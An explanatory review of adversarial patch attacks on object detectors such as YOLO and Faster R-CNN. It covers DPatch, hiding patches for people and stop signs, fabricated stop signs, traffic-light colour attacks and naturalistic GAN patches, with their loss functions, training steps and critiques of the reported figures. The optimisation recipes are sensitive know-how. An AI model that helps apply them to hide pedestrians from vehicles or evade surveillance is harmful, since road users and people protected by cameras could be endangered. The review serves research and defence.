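# Adversarial patches against object detectors: DPatch and later attacks

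## How object detectors work and how DPatch disables them

An adversarial patch is a visible region of an image whose pixels an attacker has optimised to make a vision model fail on many different images. Older adversarial examples changed every pixel of one image too slightly for a person to notice. A patch concentrates a large change in one area, often small enough to print as a sticker and place in front of a camera. *Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method for image classifiers, which assign one label to a whole image. In its demonstration, a classifier labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence, but switched to "toaster" with 99% confidence when a printed patch was added to the table.

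An object detector outputs a set of boxes around the objects in an image, each with a class label and a confidence score. Developers build detectors into driving systems and surveillance cameras. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2018) adapted the adversarial patch to detectors in *AdvDetPatch*, and renamed the attack DPatch in the workshop version, *DPATCH*. They claimed that a 40-by-40-pixel square in the corner of an image, touching none of the objects, could make a detector miss almost all of them.

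### From pixels to boxes

A detector starts from many candidate boxes and discards nearly all of them. For each box, the network estimates its position and size, the probability that it contains an object (its objectness), and the probability of each class if it does.

YOLO, which Redmon, Divvala and colleagues (2015) presented in *You Only Look Once*, is a one-stage detector: it makes all its predictions in a single pass. It divides the image into a 7-by-7 grid, and the cell that contains an object's centre is responsible for that object. Every cell predicts two boxes and one set of class probabilities, so there are 98 boxes in all. The score of a box for class *i* is

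$$\Pr(\text{Class}_i \mid \text{Object}) \times \Pr(\text{Object}) \times \text{IoU}$$

where IoU, intersection over union, is the area that the predicted and true boxes share, divided by the area they cover together. (At test time the network has to estimate it.)

Faster R-CNN (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) works in two stages. A region proposal network slides over a map of image features and, at each position, gives an objectness score to nine reference boxes, or anchors, of different sizes and shapes. An image of 1000 by 600 pixels has about 20,000 anchors. Removing proposals that overlap heavily leaves about 2,000, and at test time at most 300 of these go on to the second stage, which assigns classes.

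In the final stage of both designs, the detector drops boxes that score below a confidence threshold. Where several boxes cover the same object, non-maximum suppression keeps the one with the highest score and deletes those that overlap it heavily.

Researchers count a detection as correct if its label is right and its box overlaps the true one enough, commonly with an IoU of at least 0.5. Precision is the share of detections that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector found. Average precision (AP) summarises precision across recall levels for one class, and mean average precision (mAP) averages AP over the classes, here on a scale from 0 to 100. A lower mAP under attack means a stronger attack. Missed objects, wrong labels and invented boxes all reduce mAP, so mAP alone does not show which of these failures occurred. It also depends on the confidence threshold,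 since a high threshold discards correct boxes with low scores. For a patch aimed at a single object, *Breaking the Illusion* (2024) uses a simpler measure, the detector's confidence in that object.

### Why a classifier patch leaves a detector working

Brown and colleagues looked for the patch *p* that makes a target class ŷ as probable as possible:

$$\hat{p} = \arg\max_p \; \mathbb{E}_{x,t,l}\left[\log \Pr(\hat{y} \mid A(p,x,l,t))\right]$$

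The function *A* pastes the patch into image *x* at location *l*, after a transformation *t* such as a rotation or a change of scale. The optimisation averages over random images, locations and transformations, so it favours a patch that works across all of them. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues described this technique, called expectation over transformation, in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017). At every gradient step they sampled new transformations and differentiated through them, and they clipped the pixels to the valid range for an image. They also 3D-printed a turtle made with this method and photographed it from many viewpoints. A classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs.

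A classifier gives one answer per picture, so a patch only has to outweigh everything else in view. Brown and colleagues expected a patch to have less effect on a detector. They guessed that the detector would label a toaster patch as a toaster and that the rest of the image would be unaffected. When Liu and colleagues pasted a toaster patch into a scene, Faster R-CNN still recognised all the objects, as predicted, though they show this with an example and give no count.

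They attribute this to the number of targets, writing that Faster R-CNN generates about 20,000 regions for classification. That figure is actually the number of anchors, which all get an objectness score, but only the few hundred kept after this step reach the classifier. The argument still holds, because the classifier objective doesn't reward a patch for disturbing the regions around other objects. *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks*, a survey by Sharma, Bian and colleagues (2022), similarly explains that an attacker has to defeat many proposed objects and boxes in a detector, rather than the one salient feature in a classifier.

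### How DPatch trains a patch

DPatch attacks boxes and labels together, by giving the detector's own training loss a false description of the picture. The procedure runs as follows.

1. Take a working detector, either YOLO or Faster R-CNN, and freeze its weights.
2. Fill a small square with random pixels and paste it over part of a training image. The default is a 40-by-40 square in the top left corner; several of the targeted tests use 20 by 20.
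3. Declare the patch to be the only object in the image. The "ground truth" becomes the patch's position, width and height plus a label of the attacker's choice. For a corner patch with the label "person", which has index 15, the entry is (0, 0, 40, 40, 15).
4. Run the detector, compute its loss against that entry, and backpropagate the error all the way to the input. Change only the patch's pixels, then repeat, for up to 200,000 iterations.

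Under this false annotation, every real object counts as background, so the loss is lowest when the detector detects only the patch. In Faster R-CNN, the goal is to make the patch's square the only region with high objectness. In YOLO, the goal is to make the cells under the patch score higher than all other cells.

Liu and colleagues write the targeted attack as a minimisation, with *y*ₜ and *B*ₜ the false label and box, and *s* a random shift of the patch:

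$$\hat{P}_t = \arg\min_P \; \mathbb{E}_{x,s}\left[L(A(x,s,P);\, y_t, B_t)\right]$$

The untargeted attack, which only has to break the detector, is a maximisation of the loss on the true labels and boxes:

$$\hat{P}_u = \arg\max_P \; \mathbb{E}_{x,s}\left[L(A(x,s,P);\, \hat{y}, \hat{B})\right]$$

The average covers images and shifts only. Rotation, scale and lighting, which a physical patch would have to survive, are absent.

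A second problem with the untargeted version is that the training procedure in the same paper does not match the formula. The procedure keeps the false ground truth, with the patch's own box, and sets the label to 0. This still minimises the loss towards a chosen target and does not use the true objects. The published untargeted results may therefore come from a different attack than the one in the equation.

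To show that the mechanism works as intended, Liu and colleagues counted where the detectors' candidate regions fell. With a patch in the top left corner, YOLO's regions gathered in the first two grid cells, where the patch was, instead of spreading over all the cells as they did without it. Localising the patch was harder than labelling it. For a patch with the target "bike", the class loss fell to about zero after 100,000 iterations, while the box loss was still fairly high after 200,000. Liu and colleagues considered this a success because the real objects had still lost their correct labels and boxes.

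### The Pascal VOC results

The tests use Pascal VOC 2007, a benchmark with 20 object classes. The main results below are in mAP. Where the paper's printed average doesn't match its per-class values, the recalculated average follows in brackets.

| Patch | Faster R-CNN (ResNet-101) | YOLO |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.10 | 65.70 |
| Untargeted | 2.90 | 0.00 (3.4) |
| Targeted | 0.98 (1.44) | 1.85 |
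| Trained on the other detector | 1.72 | 0.02 |

The DPatch abstract reports that the attack reduces the mAP of both detectors to "below 1%". For Faster R-CNN, only the patch with the target "cow" did so, leaving 0.38. For YOLO, only the patch trained on Faster R-CNN did. The table also prints zero for the untargeted attack on YOLO, but this is an error, because seven of the 20 classes in that row have an AP of 9.10. The text gives the untargeted result on Faster R-CNN as 0, while the table has 2.90. A fall from 65.7 to 3.4 is still a collapse, so the errors matter mostly to anyone using the exact figures as a baseline.

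The choice of target class matters far more. After 200,000 iterations against Faster R-CNN, the cow patch left an mAP of 0.38 and the tv patch 0.98, but the bike patch left about 25 and the boat patch 33.5. The headline number is therefore the result for a favourable target. The four classes were not chosen systematically, and the paper offers no tested explanation for the spread.

To test the claim that location is irrelevant, Liu and colleagues compared a bike patch fixed in the corner with one that they moved at random during training. mAP fell from 70.0 to about 25 in both cases. Bike patches are weak, however, and the test does not show whether the stronger cow patch would still reduce mAP to less than 1 if it were moved. AP for bikes fell to 0.03, while every other class kept at least 8.7, probably because the patch adds a false bike detection to every image, which ruins precision for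 bikes but leaves many of the other objects detectable.

The test of patch size used a patch that targeted the cow class. mAP was 0.38 with a patch of 20 by 20 pixels, 0.36 at 40 by 40 and 0.29 at 80 by 80. Larger patches worked better, as expected, but the smallest had already reduced mAP almost to zero, so one with sixteen times the area could lower it only slightly further. Testing size with the weaker bike or boat patch would have been more informative.

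The patches also transferred to detectors they were not optimised against. A patch trained on YOLO cut Faster R-CNN's mAP to 1.72, and one trained on Faster R-CNN cut YOLO's to 0.02. Liu and colleagues also reported that a patch trained on COCO, a larger benchmark of everyday scenes, worked against a detector trained on Pascal VOC. They conclude that an attacker who knows only the dataset can attack any detector, which is a broad claim to base on two architectures. The 0.02 is also strange because it is lower than the 1.85 from the targeted patch trained on YOLO itself, although an attacker with access to the target's gradients should normally have the advantage.

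### The missing clip and a stronger attack

Lee and Kolter (2019), in *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection*, found that DPatch never clips its pixels to the valid range, a flaw that affects all of these results. Each colour channel of a valid image lies between 0 (fully dark) and 1 (fully bright), but without clipping, the optimiser can push values far outside that range. No printer can reproduce such values and no camera can record them, so DPatch had fooled a network with inputs that do not correspond to any picture. This may also explain the odd transfer results, since extreme inputs could disrupt the features of almost any network, but neither paper tests that.

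Lee and Kolter reran the untargeted attack on YOLOv3, a later version of YOLO, with images from COCO, and compared it with an attack of their own. DPatch steps downhill on the loss for its false target ŷ:

$$\delta := \delta - \alpha \, \nabla_\delta J(h_\theta(A(\delta,x,t)), \hat{y})$$

Here δ is the patch, α the step size, *h* the detector and *J* its loss. Their replacement drops the false target and climbs the loss on the true objects *y*:

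$$\delta := \operatorname{clip}\left(\delta + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}\left(\nabla_\delta J(h_\theta(A(\delta,x,t)), y)\right),\; 0,\; 1\right)$$

Taking the sign of the gradient moves every pixel value by the same amount in the direction that raises the loss, and clipping then brings any out-of-range value back into the valid range. The techniques were all standard by 2019. The table gives mAP at an IoU of 0.5 for three confidence thresholds.

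| Threshold | No patch | DPatch, unclipped | Lee and Kolter, unclipped | DPatch, clipped | Lee and Kolter, clipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 55.4 | 9.21 | 0.25 | 39.6 | 13.8 |
| 0.1 | 50.3 | 7.23 | 0.1 | 34.7 | 10.4 |
| 0.5 | 40.9 | 4.88 | 0.05 | 26.8 | 7.2 |

When patches are limited to valid pixel values, the detector keeps about 70% of its original mAP under DPatch and 25% under the newer attack, both at the lowest threshold. Lee and Kolter call the clipped DPatch only marginally better than a random image. If so, pasting any square over the scene would produce most of the same effect.

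The unclipped patches in the table were fixed in the top left corner at 120 by 120 pixels. The clipped ones appeared anywhere in the image, at 80 to 120 pixels a side, with small random rotations and with brightness scaled by a factor between 0.4 and 1.6. The rise from 9.21 to 39.6 therefore reflects both clipping and a harder task, since Athalye and colleagues noted that a wider range of transformations generally requires a larger perturbation. Comparing the two attacks under the same conditions is still sound. In the paper's conclusion, YOLOv3 drops "from 55.4 to single digit mAP", but 55.4 is the clean score at threshold 0.001, and the table shows single-digit scores under attack only at threshold 0.5, where the clean score is 40.9.

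Lee and Kolter suspect that the DPatch loss guides the optimiser poorly because of its false annotation. The annotation contains a single box, centred in a single grid cell, so the prediction responsible for that cell dominates the loss, and most of the loss disappears once the detector recognises the patch. Detections of real objects elsewhere still count as errors, but only through their objectness scores, because cells that are empty according to the annotation incur no penalty for class or box coordinates. Redmon and colleagues made this remaining penalty even smaller in the original YOLO loss by giving confidence errors in boxes without objects half the normal weight, to keep the many empty cells from dominating training. The optimiser can therefore greatly reduce the loss while the detector still finds everything else. Lee and Kolter report that the detector often recognised the patch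 with high confidence but still detected the other objects, as it had with the toaster patch. Their own loss avoids this problem because every cell that a true box overlaps contributes to it, and it rises most when the detector misses the true objects altogether.

They also printed the patch on ordinary paper and held it in front of a webcam running YOLOv3 under natural light. It suppressed objects it did not touch, including moving ones, as long as the patch stayed still. Almost all earlier physical attacks on detectors had put the pattern on the target object. A patch can act at a distance because a detector uses context well outside each box. The original YOLO uses features from the entire image for every prediction, while each proposal in the VGG-16 version of Faster R-CNN uses a window 228 pixels wide. How far a patch's effect reaches therefore depends on the detector's design.

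In the webcam test, the patch had less influence on objects farther away. When it was at the side of the scene, Lee and Kolter had to enlarge it to suppress distant detections, and it failed to suppress detections with high enough confidence. Sharma and colleagues repeat the claim that the attack is invariant to lighting, location and transformations in real scenes, but Lee and Kolter's wording was "somewhat invariant to location", and their evidence was a set of video frames with no success rate. Lee and Kolter suggest that a well-made sign on a pavement could hide every pedestrian and car from a self-driving vehicle. However, they tested the patch on a sheet of printer paper in front of a webcam, and on a road the objects that matter may be far from the sign.

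## Patches that hide an object or invent one

DPatch and the attack by Lee and Kolter suppress detections across a whole scene, but most physical attacks have a narrower goal. A hiding attack makes the detector miss one real object, usually with a patch on the object itself, while a fabrication attack makes it report an object that is not there. A hiding patch has to push every box around the object below the confidence threshold, whereas a fabrication patch only has to lift one box above it.

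### Hiding people

Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, designed a patch of about 40 by 40 cm that an intruder could hold in front of the body. Earlier physical attacks on detectors had targeted stop signs, which all look alike. People differ in clothing, build and pose, so Thys and colleagues trained the patch on photographs of many people from INRIA, a pedestrian dataset. They ran the target detector, YOLOv2, over the photographs to locate the people and pasted the patch at a fixed position in each person's box. The patch's scale, brightness, contrast and noise varied at random, as did its rotation, by up to 20 degrees. They then ran the detector again and adjusted the patch's pixels to reduce this loss:

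$$L = \alpha L_{nps} + \beta L_{tv} + L_{obj}$$

The term that does the hiding is $L_{obj}$, the highest objectness score in the image. A single surviving box gives the person away, so the optimiser always works on the strongest one. The other two terms help the patch survive printing and filming:

$$L_{nps} = \sum_{p \in P} \min_{c \in C} |p - c| \qquad L_{tv} = \sum_{p \in P} \sqrt{\Delta_{\text{below}}(p)^2 + \Delta_{\text{right}}(p)^2}$$

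The non-printability score $L_{nps}$ sums the distance from each pixel *p* of the patch *P* to the nearest colour in *C*, a set of printable colours. Total variation, $L_{tv}$, grows with the differences Δ between each pixel and its neighbours below and to the right, so minimising it favours smooth patterns over fine noise. The weights α and β came from trial and error.

Thys and colleagues compared three versions of the hiding term by digitally pasting the patches into the INRIA test images. They measured recall, the share of people that YOLOv2 still detected at a confidence threshold of 0.4.

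| Patch | Recall (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 100 |
| Random noise | 87.14 |
| Trained to lower the class score | 77.58 |
| Trained to lower class score times objectness | 39.31 |
| Trained to lower objectness | 26.46 |

The clean score is 100% because the detector's own detections on the clean images served as the ground truth, so people whom YOLOv2 missed in those images don't count. The random patch is a more useful baseline because covering part of the body with noise already removes 13% of the detections. Compared with noise, a patch trained to lower the objectness score reduces recall by a further 61 points, and one trained to lower the class score reduces it by fewer than 10.

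The class score is a poor target because YOLOv2 gives each box a probability distribution over 80 classes. If "person" becomes less probable, other classes become more probable, and the detector can keep the box under a new label. One patch trained on the product of the objectness and class scores looked like a teddy bear, and the detector labelled it as one. Thys and colleagues expected such a patch to transfer badly to detectors not trained on that class. Lowering the objectness score instead removes the box whatever its label.

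They also filmed people holding a printed patch and judged that it worked quite well if held in the right position, but they gave no success rate. The patch transferred poorly to Faster R-CNN. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) later tested the method on eight other datasets, seven of them high-resolution driving scenes with small pedestrians. YOLOv2's mAP averaged 76.3 with the patch and 81.7 with a random one, so the patch kept almost none of its advantage over noise on these images, even though it had been trained on the same detector.

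### Hiding a stop sign

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, had already used a similar loss on stop signs:

$$J_d = \max_{\text{all } s,\, b} P_{s,b}(\text{stop sign})$$

Here $P_{s,b}$ is the probability that YOLOv2 assigns to the class "stop sign" in box *b* of grid cell *s*. The grid has 19 by 19 cells with five boxes each, so the maximum runs over 1,805 boxes. Their first patterns failed when the sign moved to another part of the image, so they placed and rotated the sign at random during training. They also added a total variation term, because pixelated patterns lost their effect at a distance.

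They tested a pair of rectangular stickers and a poster that covered the whole sign. Each video began 30 feet (9 m) from the sign and ended when the sign left the camera's view. The table shows the percentage of frames in which the detector missed the sign.

| Attack | YOLOv2, indoors | YOLOv2, outdoors | Faster R-CNN, indoors | Faster R-CNN, outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poster | 85.6 | 72.5 | 85.9 | 40.2 |
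| Stickers | 85.0 | 63.5 | 58.9 | 18.9 |

The patterns were optimised only against YOLOv2, so the Faster R-CNN columns measure transfer. The two detectors had different confidence thresholds, 0.1 for YOLOv2 and 0.8 for Faster R-CNN, so a stop sign that Faster R-CNN detected with a confidence of 0.7 would count as hidden. This makes the indoor poster result weak evidence that the attack transfers without losing effectiveness. Each percentage also comes from only 200 to 250 frames of a few seconds of video, and neighbouring frames are almost identical, so there were far fewer independent trials than frames.

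Part of the gap between indoor and outdoor results comes from context rather than light. In *Seeing isn't Believing*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2018) hid a pole-mounted stop sign from YOLOv3 in 92.4% of frames indoors and 53% outdoors. Without the pole, the outdoor rate rose to 76.6%. A detector trained on street scenes associates stop signs with poles and roads, which makes a sign harder to hide where it normally stands. Training the attack on realistic street backgrounds instead of random ones raised the outdoor rate from 31% to 53%.

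### Inventing a stop sign

For their creation attack, Eykholt and colleagues trained a sticker to make YOLOv2 report a stop sign on a bare surface. The optimisation has two steps. It first raises the box confidence, or objectness, until this passes 0.2. It then raises the probability that the object is a stop sign. YOLOv2 kept a box if the product of the two numbers was above 0.1, so with a box confidence of 0.2 the class probability has to exceed 0.5:

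$$0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.1$$

The published loss does not quite match this description. It reads

$$J_c = \text{object} + (1 - \text{object}) \cdot P_{s,b}(\text{stop sign})$$

where "object" equals 1 once the box confidence is above 0.2. Taken literally, the class term disappears at the moment when it should take over. The description in the text is the more plausible account of what they ran.

YOLOv2 detected stop signs in 25 to 79% of frames, depending on the video, when several copies of the sticker were placed on a cupboard and an office wall. Eykholt and colleagues called these results preliminary. They had filmed from within 10 feet (3 m) and had spent much less time on this attack than on the hiding attack. The results also varied with the sticker's size, its surroundings and the camera's movement.

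Distance is a particular problem for fabrication, because a pattern that resembles a stop sign from 20 m away may fill much of the frame at 5 m. Zhao and colleagues therefore nested one pattern inside another. YOLOv3 looks for objects at three scales, and they always attacked the part that finds small objects, since it relies on few pixels and is easier to fool. From far away the whole poster is a small object, while from nearby only its centre is. Their update rule changes the patch *X* accordingly:

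$$X_{i+1} = \operatorname{Clip}\begin{cases} X_i + \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}(J(X_i)), & S_p \le S_{thres} \\ X_i + \varepsilon\, M_{center}\operatorname{sign}(J(X_i)), & S_p > S_{thres} \end{cases}$$

*J* is the gradient, ε is the step size and $S_p$ is the size of the patch in the image. The step changes every pixel of a patch below the size threshold, but for larger patches the mask $M_{center}$ limits the change to the middle.

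On a cloudy day, a 60-by-60-cm poster seen head-on produced a false stop sign in over 80% of frames at distances up to 25 m. In sunshine the rate fell quickly beyond 15 m, and Zhao and colleagues attributed the drop to reflections. Fabrication worked best at close range, while their hiding attack worked best far away. Hiding succeeded in 89% of frames at 20 to 25 m, but in 70% at 10 to 15 m. This is a disadvantage for hiding, because an approaching car gets a better view of the sign.

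Fabrication sometimes transferred better than hiding, too. Outdoors, patches trained on YOLOv3 hid a stop sign from Mask R-CNN, a two-stage detector, in 9% of frames and made it detect a nonexistent one in 56.2%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that Mask R-CNN is very sensitive to stop signs, so it rarely misses a real one and easily detects a false one. In videos they filmed from a car at 6 and 30 km/h, the attacks succeeded in 60 to 81% of frames. The detector processed the videos afterwards, so the tests did not include a car's response to the attacks.

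### Printed patches in ordinary photographs

*APRICOT* (Braunegg, Chakraborty et al., 2019) tested fabrication patches in photographs taken by volunteers, whereas the designers of the attacks above chose the camera positions themselves. Using their phones, 20 volunteers took 1,011 photographs of 60 printed patches in public places. The patches covered ten target classes, such as apple, person and suitcase, with a round and a square version of each for three detectors: Faster R-CNN and the one-stage detectors SSD and RetinaNet. An attack succeeded if the detector reported the target class in a box that overlapped the patch. For comparison, Braunegg and colleagues also pasted the same patches digitally into COCO images.

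The table shows white-box success rates in per cent, first for all images, then for those where the patch covered less than 10% of the picture.

| Detector | Digital, all | Printed, all | Digital, small | Printed, small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 50 | 17 | 7 | 15 |
| SSD | 23 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| RetinaNet | 39 | 3 | 5 | 1 |

Printed patches did much worse than digital ones, but much of the gap may come from size. Only about a third of the digital patches were small, compared with 94% of the photographed ones, which typically filled about 2% of the picture. Among small patches, the printed ones did better than the digital ones on Faster R-CNN, and hardly any of either kind worked on the other two detectors. The photographs show that patches of this kind rarely produce the intended object at the sizes people happened to photograph, but not how much printing and filming alone weaken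 a patch.

Success rates for printed patches are much higher if any label counts, at 43% on Faster R-CNN, 20% on SSD and 29% on RetinaNet. These untargeted rates are misleading because COCO has no class for a sheet of patterned card, so a detector that detects a bright square may assign it the nearest label available. In the digital tests, detectors often labelled square patches as kites and round ones as doughnuts. The photographs gave similar results, with round patches also labelled as umbrellas and frisbees. An ordinary colourful card might have the same effect, but the dataset contains no such cards for comparison.

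### From missed frames to failed systems

Eykholt and colleagues pointed out that they had attacked only the detector, and that a real vehicle would generally act on a majority of frames rather than a few. An object scored as missed may also have been partly detected. Cao and colleagues explain that a patch often splits a person's box into several smaller ones or leaves a box around only the upper body. If these boxes have an IoU of less than 0.5 with the true box, the person counts as missed under mAP, although a car would still brake. They propose counting a person as hidden only if no predicted box touches the person.

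In a small road test, Cao and colleagues fixed a patch on A4 paper to a pedestrian's chest and filmed from a car approaching at about 7 km/h from 20 m away. During the last 4 m, YOLOv4-tiny, a compact version of YOLO, did not detect the person for 69 consecutive frames, or 2.3 seconds. With the patch by Thys and colleagues, the longest gap was 12 frames. A blank sheet of paper had no such effect. But covering 20 m at this speed takes about ten seconds, so the detector must have found the pedestrian at least once earlier, and a car that kept track of earlier detections could have stopped. The test also used only one person, who stood still and faced the camera.

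In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023), Wang, Luo and colleagues examined the effect of such memory in a simulator. They filmed printed stop signs from the driver's side of the road, measured how often each detector missed them at distances from 45 m down to 4 m, and removed detections from the simulation at the same rates. Tracking, planning and control software then drove the car. They tested five combinations of a published attack and a detector, with ten runs at each of 25, 30 and 35 mph. The car never crossed the stop line, although the most effective attack, a reproduction of Eykholt and colleagues' attack on YOLOv2, succeeded in 71.2% of frames on average.

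That average is inflated because it covers nine distance bands, and in the five beyond 20 m YOLOv2 could not detect the unaltered sign either. By the same calculation, the unaltered sign would have a "success rate" of 66.4%. Between 5 and 10 m, where YOLOv2 detected the unaltered sign in every frame, the attack hid the sign in only 10% of frames.

The attacks failed in the simulator because the tracker drops a sign only after several consecutive missed detections, and because the attacks were too weak at the distances where the car must start braking. At 30 mph the car needs about 15 m to stop, but between 15 and 20 m YOLOv3 still detected one of the attacked signs in 90.4% of frames.

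Wang and colleagues corrected for this by retraining the patches only for distances at which the car can still stop, and by matching the sign sizes in training to those a moving camera records. An object's size in pixels, *s*, is inversely proportional to its distance, so at constant speed the number of frames at each size is proportional to 1/*s*². Earlier attacks sampled sizes uniformly, which gave too little weight to distant signs. With both changes, the car ran the stop sign in about 70% of runs on average. The original attacks' violation rate of zero also depends on the settings. With gentler braking, the unmodified attack on YOLOv5 at 35 mph caused violations in 20% of runs with one tracker configuration and 50% with another.

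Commercial cars have proved harder to fool. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested three published hiding attacks on four recent models from popular brands. They trained the patches on public detectors, placed stop signs and 25 mph speed-limit signs on the roof of a car park, and drove past at 5 mph to see whether the car displayed the sign. Every car displayed the signs when they had no patch. Of 30 combinations of attack, training detector, sign and car, 28 failed in all three runs. The other two, which both used the stop sign and the same car model, succeeded every time. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% reported in the original papers for transfer between detectors.

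Three of the four cars also kept a sign in memory after detecting it for one second, and held it there for at least a minute, until they had driven past its position. A hiding attack on such a car has to succeed throughout the approach, while a fabrication attack needs to succeed only once. Memory can't fully explain the cars' resistance, because the one car without it resisted every attack and the car that was fooled had it. Poor transfer to unknown detectors probably matters at least as much. The road tests included no fabrication attacks, so their predicted advantage remains untested on these cars.

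The same reasoning applies to surveillance. In the best result of Thys and colleagues, the detection rate was 26%. If each frame had an independent 26% chance of revealing an intruder, and one detection set off the alarm, the intruder would get through ten frames undetected less than 5% of the time. Real frames are not independent, and an alarm may require several detections, so the intruder's real chances could be much better. Thys and colleagues did not test an alarm system.

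Changing an object's label avoids some of these obstacles. In *Fool the Stoplight*, Pavlitska, Robb and colleagues (2025) used full knowledge of a detector to design printed patches that, placed under traffic lights, would make it report red as green. They tested the patches on a self-driving research car that checks its detections against a map and combines them over time. The car's software filtered out invented lights and treated vanished ones as "unknown", but it could accept a light in the right place with the wrong colour. The attack failed under a bright, clear sky and worked only inconsistently under cloud. At junctions with several lights, attacking one had no effect because the software relied on the others.

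When the attack worked, the car drove on towards the red light without slowing down. Within 7 m, the detected colour sometimes flickered between red and green, and the car alternated between holding its speed and braking hard. Within 2 m, the car always recognised the red light, but too late to stop before the line, and it came to a halt inside the junction. Pavlitska and colleagues do not report how many runs ended this way.

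## Patches made to look natural

Most of the patches above are garish, abstract patterns that people easily notice. A guard may stop an intruder whose patch fooled the camera, and anyone who sees an odd sticker on a stop sign can peel it off. Naturalistic patches are meant to avoid this by resembling ordinary pictures, such as a dog printed on a T-shirt. Researchers mostly present them as protection against unwanted surveillance, but intruders could use them too.

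Hu, Kung and colleagues (2021), in *Naturalistic Physical Adversarial Patch for Object Detectors*, generated their patch images with a generative adversarial network (GAN), which consists of two neural networks trained against each other. The generator turns lists of random numbers, called latent vectors, into images, and the discriminator is trained to distinguish these from real photographs. After training, the generator can produce realistic images on its own. Similar vectors generally produce similar images, so a small change to the vector might alter a dog's fur or pose, but it won't scatter noise over single pixels.

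### Searching the generator instead of the pixels

Hu and colleagues mainly used BigGAN, a generator that makes pictures of a chosen class, and usually chose "dog". They froze the generator *G* and the detector and changed only the latent vector *z*, which has 120 coordinates.

1. Draw each coordinate of *z* from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1) and generate the patch, *P* = *G*(*z*).
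2. Use the detector to find the people in a batch of photographs, and paste *P* onto their clothes.
3. Run the detector again and compute the loss.
4. Backpropagate through the detector and the generator to *z*, update it, and clip each coordinate to a limit τ. Repeat for 1,000 passes through the training images.

The detection loss is

$$L_{det} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_j\left[D^j_{obj}(I'_i)\, D^j_{cls}(I'_i)\right]$$

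where $I'_i$ is the *i*-th of *N* images with patches, and $D^j_{obj}$ and $D^j_{cls}$ are the objectness and the "person" probability of box *j*. As in the attack by Thys and colleagues, the optimiser works on the strongest remaining box in each image. The total loss adds the same smoothness term as theirs, with a weight of 0.1, and the update with step size η is

$$z_t = \kappa\left(z_{t-1} - \eta\nabla L_{total}\right), \qquad \kappa(z)_i = \min(\max(z_i, -\tau), \tau)$$

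(The published formula has a plus sign before η, which would raise the loss, but the text describes a minimisation.)

Clipping is supposed to keep the picture realistic. The generator was trained on vectors drawn from a standard normal distribution, so its output for a vector far outside that range may not resemble anything. But the default limit of 50 hardly restricts the search. The largest of 120 standard normal coordinates is almost always between 2 and 4 in absolute value, so a coordinate can move to more than ten times its normal range before it is clipped. *Supplemental Materials for Naturalistic Physical Adversarial Patch for Object Detectors* lists the batch sizes and the loss weight but does not mention the limit. The fixed class, the starting vector and the small learning rate probably do more to keep the dog recognisable, but they don't always succeed. In *AdvART*, Guesmi, Bilasco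 and colleagues (2023) ran the method from different starting vectors, and some runs ended in unrealistic patterns.

### Comparison with a plain square

The table shows AP for people in the INRIA test images. As in the tests by Thys and colleagues, the score without a patch is 100 by definition. "Ensemble" is a patch trained on YOLOv2, YOLOv3 and YOLOv4-tiny together, and UPC is an earlier camouflage pattern trained on Faster R-CNN.

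| Patch | YOLOv2 | YOLOv3 | YOLOv3-tiny | YOLOv4 | YOLOv4-tiny | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural, trained on YOLOv2 | 12.06 | 43.50 | 32.12 | 50.56 | 24.89 | 52.54 |
| Natural, YOLOv3 | 56.67 | 34.93 | 41.46 | 56.29 | 37.46 | 61.78 |
| Natural, YOLOv3-tiny | 31.61 | 28.81 | 10.02 | 65.13 | 18.61 | 55.08 |
| Natural, YOLOv4 | 44.27 | 56.59 | 56.61 | 22.63 | 50.04 | 59.42 |
| Natural, YOLOv4-tiny | 34.68 | 37.79 | 21.69 | 46.80 | 8.67 | 59.97 |
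| Natural, Faster R-CNN | 28.26 | 39.05 | 37.06 | 51.46 | 29.06 | 42.47 |
| Natural, ensemble | 49.42 | 35.46 | 25.29 | 51.71 | 18.51 | 61.28 |
| Plain grey | 72.66 | 74.17 | 67.52 | 66.52 | 64.74 | 61.54 |
| Plain white | 69.63 | 74.93 | 66.45 | 72.48 | 59.66 | 65.40 |
| Random noise | 75.03 | 73.75 | 78.91 | 76.71 | 75.74 | 73.00 |
| Thys and colleagues | 2.13 | 22.51 | 8.74 | 12.89 | 3.25 | 39.41 |
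| UPC | 48.62 | 54.40 | 63.82 | 64.21 | 57.93 | 61.87 |

Every natural-looking patch is much stronger than a plain one against the detector it was trained on. On YOLOv4-tiny, average precision (AP) is 8.67 with the dog patch and 64.74 with a grey square. The unconstrained patch by Thys and colleagues lowers AP further, to 3.25, even though it was trained on a different detector, YOLOv2.

The patches transfer much less well to Faster R-CNN. A grey square covering part of each person already reduces AP to 61.54. The natural patch trained on YOLOv2 lowers AP by a further 9 points and the one trained on YOLOv3-tiny by a further 6, but the other four patches trained on YOLO models are all within about 2 points of the grey square. These four do little beyond covering part of the person. Compared only with random noise, the six patches would have appeared to lower AP by 11 to 20 points.

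The search also depends heavily on chance. The patch trained on YOLOv3-tiny is stronger against YOLOv3 than the patch trained on YOLOv3, and the ensemble patch still leaves YOLOv2, one of its training targets, with a score of 49.42. In the supplement, three patches trained on YOLOv4-tiny from different starting vectors leave an average score of 14.95, with a standard deviation of 4.44. The headline result of 8.67 is the best of these three runs, so the other two must average about 18.

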